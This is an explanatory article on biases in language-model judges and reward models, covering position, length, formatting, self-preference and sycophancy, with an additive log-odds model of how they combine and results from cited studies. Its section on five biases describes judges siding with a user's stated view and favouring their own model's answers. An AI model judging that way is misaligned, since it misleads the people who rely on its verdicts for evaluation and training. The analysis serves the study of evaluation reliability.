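# How Known Biases of Language Models Combine in a Single Judgement

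## Language models as judges, and the biases found in them

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score an answer or choose the better of two. Developers of chat assistants turned to such judges because open-ended questions have no answer key, human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics only count words shared with a reference text. LLM judges are known to favour answers for reasons other than quality, including an answer's position in the prompt, its length, its formatting, who wrote it, and whether the user agrees with it. Researchers have mostly measured these biases one at a time, but several can affect the same ordinary verdict.

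### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential set-up. In its pairwise form, a program fills a template with a user's question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The template instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short comparison and ends with a code for A, B or a tie, which a second program extracts. The template also instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but the paper still found biases in the judgements.

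The search for the code is more fragile than it sounds. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" express the same choice, while a simple matching rule may catch only one of them. An alternative is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible votes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the preference of a judge J on question x as

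s_J(x, A, B) = P_J(vote = A | x, A, B),

a number between 0 and 1. This keeps something that the bare verdict throws away, since a vote for A looks the same whether s was 0.51 or 0.99.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, which in the 2023 template is a rating from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgements when there are many systems to compare, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. However, Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scoring to miss small differences, and expected its scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. The two formats do not always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer scored 5 may not win a direct comparison with one scored 4. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

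Benchmarks average these verdicts. MT-Bench, the question set in the 2023 paper, has 80 questions of two turns each, and a system's mark is the mean of 160 scores from the judge GPT-4. Benchmarks that use pairwise verdicts usually report a win rate. In training, a judge can replace human annotators in labelling which of two responses is better, and developers then fit a new model to those labels. A judge can also pick the best of several candidate answers when a system is running. Gu and colleagues warn that heavy use of judge-made labels may amplify biases the judge already has.

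These biases matter because the models were, on the whole, competent judges. On pairs where neither side called a tie, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. When they included ties, and counted verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% for systems of similar strength to nearly 100% for systems far apart in strength. A bias is most likely to decide a verdict when the answers are nearly equal, and people often want a judge for those comparisons.

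### Reward models

A reward model does a related job by other means. It is a model that developers train on preference data, meaning prompts with one preferred and one rejected response, so that it gives any answer a numerical score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the usual construction. A pretrained language model reads the prompt and the answer together, and a single linear layer turns its internal representation of the last token into one number, the reward. The training objective most developers use comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) writes as

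P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Only the difference between rewards matters here. It equals the log-odds that the first answer is preferred, or ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that preference. A difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a difference of about 1.39 to 80%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single reward as the probability that an answer is correct.

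A prompted judge takes its criteria from plain-language instructions, which its user can edit. A reward model's criteria are in its weights, along with any other regularities in the preference data. If annotators tended to choose long answers, for example, the score can rise with length. A reward model of this kind also scores each answer separately, so the order of answers can't influence it, but length, formatting and agreement with the user still can. The terms for these models are not used consistently. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes prompted judges and scalar reward models from generative reward models, which are trained to judge but write out a judgement before giving a preference. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "generative reward modeling" for prompted judges as well.

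### Five biases and how to test for them

The basic test for a bias is to change one input feature that should not affect the verdict, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "the rest" includes.

**Position bias** is favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt. It is called primacy bias when the judge favours the first answer and recency bias when it favours the last. Swapping the order of the answers tests for it. In one example from the 2023 paper, GPT-4 compared two answers on business etiquette in Japan and called whichever came first more detailed. Zheng and colleagues measured the bias with a deliberately hard test. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 returned the same result both ways in 65.0%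 of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time.

Much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias in this test was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, but when the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, it favoured the first answer in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%.

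**Verbosity bias** is a preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing of value. A judge that prefers a longer answer because it covers more has made no mistake, so the test is to pad an answer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list, and placed the rephrased items in front of the originals. One padded answer, on molecular biology, listed transcription and translation twice each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three judges called a tie between identical answers, so they were not simply voting at random. The direction of the bias can also differ between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges leaned towards the longer response, and one, Claude Sonnet 4, leaned towards the shorter.

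**Style bias** is favouring an answer for its formatting, such as markdown, when the content is the same. For example, a judge might prefer instructions for descaling a kettle when they appear as four bullet points under a bold heading rather than as a plain paragraph. The test is to add or strip the markup without changing the sentences. This is difficult to do cleanly because a heading adds words, and a model told to "add structure" will often rewrite the sentences too, so the length changes along with the formatting. The term can also have a different meaning; in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), "style bias" refers to a preference for a confident tone.

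A judge shows **self-preference** when it favours text written by itself or its model family more than the text's quality warrants. A strong model that chooses its own answer nine times in ten may not be biased, because its answer may be the better one that often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with gold judgments, which stand in for the answers' real quality.

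The basic test is to change the author and keep the quality, and there are two ways to do it. One changes only the label. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, showed ten judges the same item, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model, and all ten gave higher scores under the first label. The items were sets of story constraints that models had picked from a common pool, with no prose of their own. That isolates the label very well, but the size of the effect may not carry over to written answers. The other way replaces the text. Roytburg and colleagues take a question on which the judge's own answer o_J is inferior to a reference answer o_R, find an answer o_K by another model that is also inferior, and compute

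Δs = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) − s_J(x, o_K, o_R).

If the average difference is above zero, the judge gives its own poor answers more credit than it gives other poor answers. A judge could pass one of these tests and fail the other, because the first measures how it responds to a claim about authorship and the second measures how it responds to the text.

**Sycophancy** is siding with the user's stated view because the user holds it. For example, a user might submit two proofs for comparison and remark that the second looks right to her. A test for sycophancy gives the judge the same two proofs three times, with the user favouring the first, favouring the second, and expressing no opinion. The most important comparison is between the two conditions in which the user takes opposite views. A judge that moves towards the user's opinion once may have sensibly treated it as evidence, but the user cannot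 be right both times.

### From three biases to twelve

In their 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues named the first three judge biases: position, verbosity and what they called self-enhancement. They concluded that their data were too limited to establish the last. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They added that a controlled study would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

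Later papers catalogued more biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) listed twelve, including the original three. Four of the others were leanings towards famous model names, majority opinion, citations (even fake ones) and emotional tone. Three more were sensitivity to irrelevant details, to the stated identity of an answer's author and to being told that an answer had been revised. The remaining two were overlooking faulty reasoning behind a correct result, and giving a different verdict when reasoning step by step. The list does not include formatting or sycophancy. The closest entry to sycophancy is the leaning towards majority opinion, where the judge is told that 90% of people prefer one answer, but that is the opinion of a crowd rather than the user.

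For most of the twelve biases, a language model altered the answer or the instructions, and the researchers measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same, which they called the robustness rate. Judges also change their verdicts when nothing has been altered, so the study reported a consistency rate for exact repeats. GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict in 81.8% of cases when the order of answers changed and in 85.6% of cases on an exact repeat, so these figures don't show a marked position bias. For ChatGPT the two figures were 56.6% and 90.6%, which show a clear position bias.

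A robustness rate also omits the direction of the change. So does the study's measure of self-enhancement, which is the absolute gap between the score a judge gives its own answers and the score other judges give them. ChatGPT's error was 8.9% and Claude-3.5's was 7.5%, but ChatGPT scored its own answers lower than other judges did (5.21 against 5.72), while Claude-3.5 scored its own higher. This omission may be acceptable in a catalogue of weaknesses, but working out how two biases combine requires the direction, because biases in the same direction add up and opposed ones can leave the verdict unchanged.

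Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the percentages may differ for newer judges. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) repeated the order, padding and own-answer tests on newer judges that also read images, and found all three biases again.

### Bias on average and confidence in one verdict

Calibration concerns the confidence attached to each verdict, rather than the pattern across many verdicts that a bias describes. A judge is calibrated if its verdicts are right as often as its confidence implies, so 80 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Any mismatch between confidence and accuracy is miscalibration. The confidence may be a figure the judge states in words, the probability of its vote, or an estimate somebody makes afterwards. Deciding whether a verdict is right requires an outside standard, such as a checkable answer or a majority of human raters. Reward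 models can be checked the same way, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference in rewards into a probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists calibration on held-out comparisons among the things to verify before trusting such a model.

A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and reports 80% confidence each time. The better answer comes first in 50 pairs and second in the other 50. The judge is right on 47 of the first group and 33 of the second, so its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. But it is biased toward the first position, choosing that answer 64 times. Its verdicts for the first answer are right 47 times out of 64, or 73%, and its verdicts for the second are right 33 times out of 36, or 92%. The reported 80% is therefore too high when the judge chooses the first answer and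 too low when it chooses the second.

Conversely, a judge that favors neither position but reports 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time produces fair win rates and misleading confidence. Randomizing the order of the answers, one of the remedies in the 2023 paper, helps a benchmark because each system gets the advantage of going first about equally often over many pairs. It doesn't help someone relying on a single verdict, because one of the two answers still came first.

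That person's position is harder than the example suggests, because order is seldom the only influence on a verdict. The winning answer may have come first, been twice as long as its rival, used bullet points, and come from the judge's own model family, and the user may have already said she liked it. Researchers have studied each of these features and estimated its average effect, but what someone can infer from them together about this one verdict, and how far to trust it, depends first on how the effects combine.

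## How several biases combine in one verdict

Suppose a judge compares two answers, A and B, and A comes first in the prompt. A simple model of the verdict adds up everything that pushes the judge towards A or away from it:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = q + b_pos + b_len + b_self

P is the probability that the judge prefers A, so the left side is the log-odds of that preference. On the right, q is the difference in quality between the two answers. The other terms are the effects of A's place in the prompt (b_pos), the difference in length (b_len) and the judge's own model family having written one of the answers (b_self). Each term, including q, is positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. Formatting and the user's stated opinion would each add another term.

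If the terms add up to z, the probability of A is P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the same conversion as for reward models. A sum of 0.8 gives odds of e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 69%. Adding a term to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a length bias of +0.8 multiplies the odds of A by about 2.2, whatever else is in the sum.

This is the Bradley–Terry model with extra terms. The idea is older than language models: *DIAL* (2026) credits Davidson and Beaver with an order effect for paired comparisons in 1977. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the model out in full as

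ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_A − θ_B + Σ c_m (x_A,m − x_B,m) + κ.

θ_A and θ_B are the qualities of the two answers. x_A,m is the amount of feature m in answer A, for example 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and c_m is the log-odds that one unit of the feature is worth to this judge. The sum runs over all the features. κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. If the answers trade places, every difference between them changes sign, but κ stays the same because it belongs to the slot.

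*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the first equation with the same three biases, but multiplies the quality difference by each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly the judge responds to quality. A given bias matters more in a judge with low sensitivity, because the quality difference does less to outweigh it. In a refit of 65,208 published verdicts from four datasets, adding a position term cut the log loss on held-out questions by 14–23%. (Log loss is a measure of prediction error that penalises a model for giving a low probability to the verdict that occurred.) Length and family terms helped much less, lowering the loss from 0.529 to 0.522 on the Chatbot Arena data and changing it only in the fourth decimal place on another dataset. These results are good evidence for a position term, but they don't show that the biases simply add up, because the model has no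 interaction terms to compare against.

### Three biases at once

Suppose a judge has a position bias of +0.4, a length bias of +0.8 and a self-preference of +0.6, all favouring A. These numbers are invented, but the position bias is modest. On its own, it gives the first of two equally good answers a 60% chance of winning, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that three judges chose the first answer 61–66% of the time. The table shows A's chance of winning at three quality differences.

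| | B much better (q = −2) | Equal (q = 0) | A better (q = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 12% | 50% | 73% |
| Position only | 17% | 60% | 80% |
| Length only | 23% | 69% | 86% |
| Self-preference only | 20% | 65% | 83% |
| Prediction from adding the three separate effects | 36% | 93% | 103% |
| All three biases together | 45% | 86% | 94% |

At q = −2, the biases together raise A's chance from 12% to 45%. Tested one at a time, they raise it by about 5, 11 and 8 percentage points, which would predict 36%. At q = +1, adding the separate effects gives an impossible 103%, while the real figure is 94%. A researcher who compared these figures might conclude that the biases amplify one another at q = −2 and dampen one another at q = +1.

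The judge is the same in both columns, and the three biases add exactly 1.8 to the log-odds in each, with no interaction on that scale. The apparent amplification and dampening come from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, which is steep around 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. At q = −2, each bias moves the verdict onto a steeper part of the curve, where the next bias has more effect, while at q = +1, each bias moves it onto a flatter part, where the next has less.

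So saying that two biases amplify each other means little without specifying a scale. Probabilities are better for working out how many verdicts will change, and on that scale the jump from 12% to 45% is real. Log-odds are better for working out whether a judge weighs length differently when it recognises its own writing, provided the log-odds model is roughly right. No change of scale can remove an interaction in which the effect changes sign, as it would if extra length helped the judge's own answers and hurt everyone else's.

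Because of the curve, averaging over both orders can also understate a judge's preference. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and A is better by q = 1. Without the position bias, A would win 73% of the time. With it, A wins 96% of the time from the first slot and 23% from the second, for an average of 60%. This average favours neither slot, but it is still below 73%. Liu and colleagues show that, for nearly equal answers, averaging over both orders shrinks a judge's apparent sensitivity by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the chance of choosing the first of two equal answers minus the chance of choosing the second. D is 0.8 for this judge, so only about 36% of its sensitivity remains. In one of their datasets, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity after averaging was 54% of that estimated by a model with a position term. The median for 15 judges was 93%,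 so the problem is serious only for judges with a strong position bias.

### Adding interactions

Two biases interact on the log-odds scale when one changes the strength of the other. Suppose the judge rewards length more in its own answers than in other models' answers. Let x be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let f be 1 for the judge's own answer and 0 otherwise. When the judge compares answers A and B, the interaction term should be proportional to x_A f_A − x_B f_B. The product of the two differences, (x_A − x_B)(f_A − f_B), is the wrong term because it stays the same when A and B are swapped, and the interaction's effect on the log-odds of choosing A should change sign.

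This goes wrong when the answers swap labels. Suppose A is long and written by the judge, while B is short and written by another model. Both differences are +1, and so is their product. Swapping the labels makes both differences −1, but their product is still +1. The interaction term now favours the short answer by another model only because it is labelled A.

The solution is to put the product into each answer's own score and take the difference afterwards:

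u_A = θ_A + c_len x_A + c_self f_A + c_both x_A f_A

ln(P / (1 − P)) = u_A − u_B + κ

B's score, u_B, has the same form. Exchanging the two answers now reverses the sign of u_A − u_B, as it should, and does not change κ. If c_both is 0.5, an answer that is both long and the judge's own gets an extra 0.5. In the worked example, this raises A's chance from 45% to 57% at q = −2, and from 94% to 96% at q = +1. The interaction is the same size in both cases, but it would be much easier to detect at q = −2.

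Position can interact with content too, although a slot has no score of its own. A judge might give length a weight of c₁ in the first answer and c₂ in the second. Then the contribution of length is

c₁x_A − c₂x_B = ½(c₁ + c₂)(x_A − x_B) + ½(c₁ − c₂)(x_A + x_B).

The first part is an ordinary length bias. The second part doesn't change sign when the answers swap positions, so it is a position bias that grows with the combined length of the answers. Someone who measured this judge's position bias on short answers would underestimate it on long ones.

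### Reinforcement, cancellation and masking

Two biases reinforce each other when they shift a verdict in the same direction, and partly or completely cancel when they shift it in opposite directions. One bias masks another when a test based on the verdicts underestimates the second or fails to detect it.

Whether two biases reinforce or cancel usually depends on the pair of answers. If a judge has primacy bias and verbosity bias, both favor the same answer when the longer one comes first, but they favor different answers when it comes second.

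Xu and colleagues provide realistic values. They built answers to factual questions out of true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality, and added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some of them. They asked fifteen judges to compare the answers in both orders and fitted their version of the model to the results. For Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, the estimated effect was +1.45 for elaboration and +1.08 for being first. If two answers are equally good, these values give the elaborate one a 93% chance of being chosen when it comes first and 59% when it comes second.

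Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had a similar taste for elaboration, at +1.32, but its position term was −1.30, a recency bias. An elaborate answer in the first slot gets +1.32 − 1.30, or almost nothing, and wins about half the time against an equally good terse answer. In the second slot it wins 93% of the time. A researcher who always put the elaborate answer first would conclude that this judge had neither bias, and removing only one of the two would leave the other unopposed. (The researchers fitted the Gemini values to only three sets of answers. All the elaboration values also depend on the assumption that elaborate answers are no better on average, which was true here by design.)

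A strong bias can also mask a weaker one without opposing it. Liu and colleagues report that one judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of verdicts when given the same pairs in both orders. A preference of 99% is about 4.6 in log-odds. If that judge also had a length bias of +0.8, putting the longer answer first would raise the rate at which it chose the first answer only from 99% to 99.5%, and detecting that difference would take thousands of verdicts.

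### Why close contests are the most exposed

Adding a small amount b to the log-odds changes the probability P by about b × P(1 − P). This change is largest at P = 50%, where it is about five times as large as at 95%. If the only bias is a position bias of 0.4 and the answers are equally good, moving A from the first slot to the second lowers its chance of being chosen from 60% to 40%. If A is better by q = 3, the same move lowers it from 97% to 93%.

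A judge with a fixed position bias can therefore look badly biased on one set of answer pairs and almost unbiased on another. This may partly explain why GPT-4 was much more consistent in Zheng and colleagues' tests when one answer came from a much weaker model.

When several biases all favor A, they change its chance of winning most when A is worse than B by half their total push, rather than when the two are exactly tied. For a total push of 1.8, this happens at q = −0.9, where the biases raise A's chance of winning from 29% to 71%. If the judge always returned the more probable verdict, the biases would make A win whenever B was better by less than 1.8.

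Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied quality and position bias across 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias* (not the 2026 paper with the same main title). On the MT-Bench questions, each judge compared answers from 30 models with answers from one baseline model, Vicuna-13B, in both orders. On DevBench, a set of software design tasks, the baseline answers came from humans. The main measure was position consistency, the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders. GPT-4 scored 82% on MT-Bench and Claude-3-Haiku 57%. GPT-4 repeated its choice 97% of the time when given an identical prompt again, so chance doesn't explain its inconsistency.

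Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate against the baseline and 50%, counting each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win. For every judge, consistency was lowest when the win rate was near 50% and rose towards both extremes. They then used regression to test which variables helped predict consistency, and compared the regressions by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra variables (lower is better). On MT-Bench, leaving out the quality gap worsened the AIC from −13,312 to −12,559, slightly more than leaving out the judge's identity did. Leaving out answer length changed it only to −13,311. On DevBench, the judge's identity mattered much more than the quality gap.

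The link between consistency and the quality gap is partly built into the measure, because the gap is calculated from the judges' own verdicts. If a model wins a share w of pairs in both orders and loses a share l in both, its win rate differs from 50% by half of w − l. That difference is the gap, so consistency, which is w + l, must be at least twice the gap. A gap of 40 points requires a consistency of at least 80% for any judge. But a small gap does not require low consistency, since a judge could be consistent on every question and still split its wins evenly between the two models. The low consistency found at small gaps is therefore real evidence that close contests are the most exposed to position bias.

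Answer length hardly helped to predict consistency, which is some evidence that position bias does not grow with the combined length of the answers. The regression used average lengths, though, so it could have missed this interaction in individual pairs.

### Biased verdicts can be right

A bias pushes the verdict towards one answer, which may be the better one. When it is, the bias makes a correct verdict more likely, so biases can raise accuracy on a test.

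Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, show this with computer code. They used 5,352 pairs from an existing benchmark, each with one correct and one incorrect response, which the benchmark's makers had checked by running tests or comparing outputs. The judge had to pick the correct one. The researchers left the code alone and added short notes about the two assistants to the prompt. One note, for example, described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. The notes always went with the slots, so they described the correct answer in half of the trials and the incorrect one in the other half. These are the results for one judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on writing code:

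| Description of the first answer | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Confident in tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The "refined" note raised accuracy by 26 points when it pointed to the correct answer and lowered it by 27 when it pointed to the wrong one. Average accuracy barely changed, so a balanced test that reported only the average would have missed the effect. The "detailed" note had the opposite effect. It pushed the judge away from the first answer, which this judge otherwise tended to favour, so it improved accuracy when the correct answer came second.

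The notes and position interact very little when measured in log-odds, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reversal between the two columns as an interaction between them. The "refined" note moved the judge towards the first answer by 1.45 when that answer was correct and by 1.37 when it was wrong. The columns reverse because moving towards the first answer counts as a success only when that answer is correct. The study could not show whether a note works differently in each slot, because the favourable note always described the first answer.

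The same conversion gives a rough idea of what this judge was responding to. Without notes, its verdicts fit a preference of about 0.34 for the first slot and only 0.11 for the correct answer. With the "refined" note, the push towards the first slot rises to 1.75 and the preference for the correct answer stays small, at 0.15. (These figures come from averages over many pairs, and the curve distorts averages, so they are only approximate.)

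Difficulty has the effect the model predicts, at least for another judge, Qwen3-4B. When the correct answer came first, the "refined" note raised accuracy by 3 points on easy coding problems and by 15 on hard ones. In log-odds, the shifts were 0.53 on easy problems, 0.40 on medium and 0.60 on hard. The results fit the model less well when the correct answer came second, where the shifts towards the first answer were 0.29, 0.47 and 0.59. Missing verdicts may have distorted these figures, since the study's general-purpose Qwen set-up gave a usable answer only about 44% of the time.

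The third judge, a GPT model, was much more accurate, but the notes affected it too. Its accuracy on writing code rose from 80% to 89% with the "refined" note and fell to 70% with the "detailed" note. The researchers tested this judge only with the correct answer first, so the rise to 89% could mean that it judged better or that it became more biased toward the first answer.

### What the model assumes

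The main assumption is that the effects of the biases add up in log-odds. Xu et al. and Liu et al. both build this assumption into their models. The code study gives it some support, but only for how one cue combines with quality, and that support comes from averages.

The model also represents each bias with one number, which is doubtful for length. Xu and colleagues found that when the content was equal, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time, but it penalised obvious padding. Elaboration and padding both make an answer longer, so no single length term can describe both effects. The size of the term is also uncertain. The values Xu and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in the main experiment imply that it would choose the elaborate version of two equal answers only about 70% of the time, averaged over both orders. The two results come from different sets of pairs,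 so they don't contradict each other, but a coefficient fitted to one set may not hold for another.

The position term, κ, can also change with the task. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Claude-3.5-Sonnet favoured neither slot on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second on DevBench, so a single κ for that judge would be wrong for at least one of the two benchmarks.

The quality term needs an outside measure of quality. Without one, the length term can count real quality as length bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but the association effectively disappeared once the analysis controlled for reference scores for the same answers.

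The additive model may not fit a judge that reasons in steps. For example, a judge might first check both answers for factual errors and compare their style only if both pass. Length would then have no effect when one answer has an error, but a large effect when neither does. The additive model would wrongly predict that enough bias can outweigh the error. A threshold causes a similar problem. If a judge ignores length up to 500 words and marks answers down beyond that, the effect of another 100 words depends on how long the answer already is.

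Biases are also harder to separate when the judge writes out its reasoning before voting. A judge that reads A first might notice a flaw in B only because A handled that point well, and then build the rest of its comparison around the flaw. Position would then have changed the judge's view of quality, so q and b_pos would no longer be separate quantities. Once the judge has written its reasons, the probability that it votes for A could also be close to 0 or 1, even if a second run would have produced different reasons and the opposite vote. For such a judge, P has to mean the share of repeated runs that favour A, and the assumption that biases add up in the log-odds of that share needs testing.

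## Telling apart biases that occur together

To work out how biases combine, a researcher first has to measure each one separately, which is difficult when the features vary together. This can go wrong even in a controlled test, as *Judging the Judges* shows (the 2026 paper in which Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers). Its author, Sadman Kabir Soumik, gave five judges pairs of answers for which the correct verdict was a tie. In one set of 50 pairs, the two answers were the same text. In another, they had the same content, once in markdown and once in plain prose. In a third, one answer was a padded version of the other, with an average of 178 words against 64. The bias score is

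b = P(judge picks the target) − P(judge picks the other answer).

The target is the first answer when testing position bias, the markdown answer for style bias and the longer answer for verbosity bias. Ties count for neither side, so an unbiased judge scores 0 and a judge that always picks the target scores 1. With a plain prompt, the position scores were at most 0.04 for every judge. The other two biases were larger:

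| Judge | Style | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for current judges. With 50 pairs and few ties, a verbosity score also has a margin of error of about ±0.27, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be due to chance.

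The style scores are more convincing, partly because Soumik checked whether people share the preference for markdown. Two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time. GPT-4o was close to the annotators, at 53%. But the style scores are averages over topics with very different results. Claude's score was +1.00 on maths and factual questions and 0.00 on creative writing.

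The position scores are the least informative, because identical answers are a weak test. A judge can call a tie because the two texts match, even if order would sway its choice between different answers of similar quality. The same judges were less consistent on real answers from MT-Bench. When Soumik showed 400 pairs in both orders and counted any disagreement as a tie, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54 and GPT-4o's from 14 to 83, so at least 42 of Gemini's verdicts and 69 of GPT-4o's changed when the order was reversed. Some of these changes may be random, but a position score near zero on identical texts does not show that order has no effect on verdicts between different answers.

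### Separating length from position

Soumik originally scored verbosity by slot, as if the longer answer always came first. But the model that wrote the padded versions sometimes returned a text shorter than the original, so the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs and second in the other 16. The corrected analysis checks which answer was actually longer in each pair, and the table above uses those scores. (One of the paper's summary claims, that all the judges prefer concise answers, evidently dates from before the correction, since the corrected scores contradict it.)

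The correction fixes the labels, but the longer answer still comes first in 34 pairs and the shorter one in 16. A judge that always picks the first answer, regardless of length, would have a verbosity score of (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

A weaker position bias changes the verbosity score by a proportionally smaller amount. A judge that ignores length and picks the first answer 60% of the time has a position score of 0.20, which adds 0.36 × 0.20, or about 0.07, to its verbosity score. Recency bias lowers the verbosity score. A judge that ignored length but picked the second answer two-thirds of the time would score −0.12, the same as Claude. There is no evidence that Claude did this, but these pairs can't rule it out.

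The solution is to show every pair in both orders, so that the longer answer comes first exactly half the time. Let b₁ be the verbosity score when the longer answer is first and b₂ the score when it is second. Then

length effect = (b₁ + b₂)/2 and position effect = (b₁ − b₂)/2.

A judge that always picks the first answer has b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, so its length effect is 0 and its position effect is 1. A judge that always picks the longer answer has b₁ = b₂ = 1, so its length effect is 1 and its position effect is 0. Soumik made this change for the style pairs, where the markdown version had always come first, so the style scores above are averages over both orders.

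The same approach can separate more features. To study length, formatting and position together, a researcher could write each answer in four versions (short and plain, short and formatted, long and plain, long and formatted) and compare every pair of versions in both orders. This design takes 12 verdicts per question and shows whether formatting matters more in long answers, which separate tests of length and formatting would miss. However, the number of verdicts grows quickly as features are added. A third feature of the text would double the versions to eight and raise the total to 56 verdicts.

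### What comes with authorship

Authorship is harder to vary on its own because two models rarely write the same text. A model's own answers may be longer than other models' answers, follow its usual formatting and be easier for it to predict. They may also be better, and a raw self-preference figure includes the effects of any such differences.

In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models make 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions, taken from five established dictionaries and from the models themselves. In the raw figures, the models preferred the first definition 65.7% of the time, and self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points.

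At that rate, a definition that always came first would beat an equally good rival by about 31 points, so a self-preference figure means little unless each model's definitions appear equally often in both slots. The figure also includes any real difference in quality. The models' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries', so a preference for longer text would have reduced the gap in those comparisons. The judges agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.357, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so a shared view of quality cannot explain all of their verdicts.

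*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) was an early attempt to explain self-preference. It used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, as the measure of quality. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.520, was the largest self-preference score among eight judges.

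However, a judge with no self-preference can get a similar score if its own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and that people and GPT-4 each pick the better answer 90% of the time, independently of each other and regardless of who wrote it. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the real figure of 88%. GPT-4 would agree with them 90% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 36% when they preferred the other, a difference of 0.54. The gap arises because most of the votes against GPT-4's answer would be human mistakes, which an unbiased judge would usually disagree with. These numbers are invented, and GPT-4 may still have been biased, but the score alone can't establish that.

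Wataoka and colleagues then measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At similar levels of perplexity, four of the six judges in this analysis chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The researchers concluded that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text.

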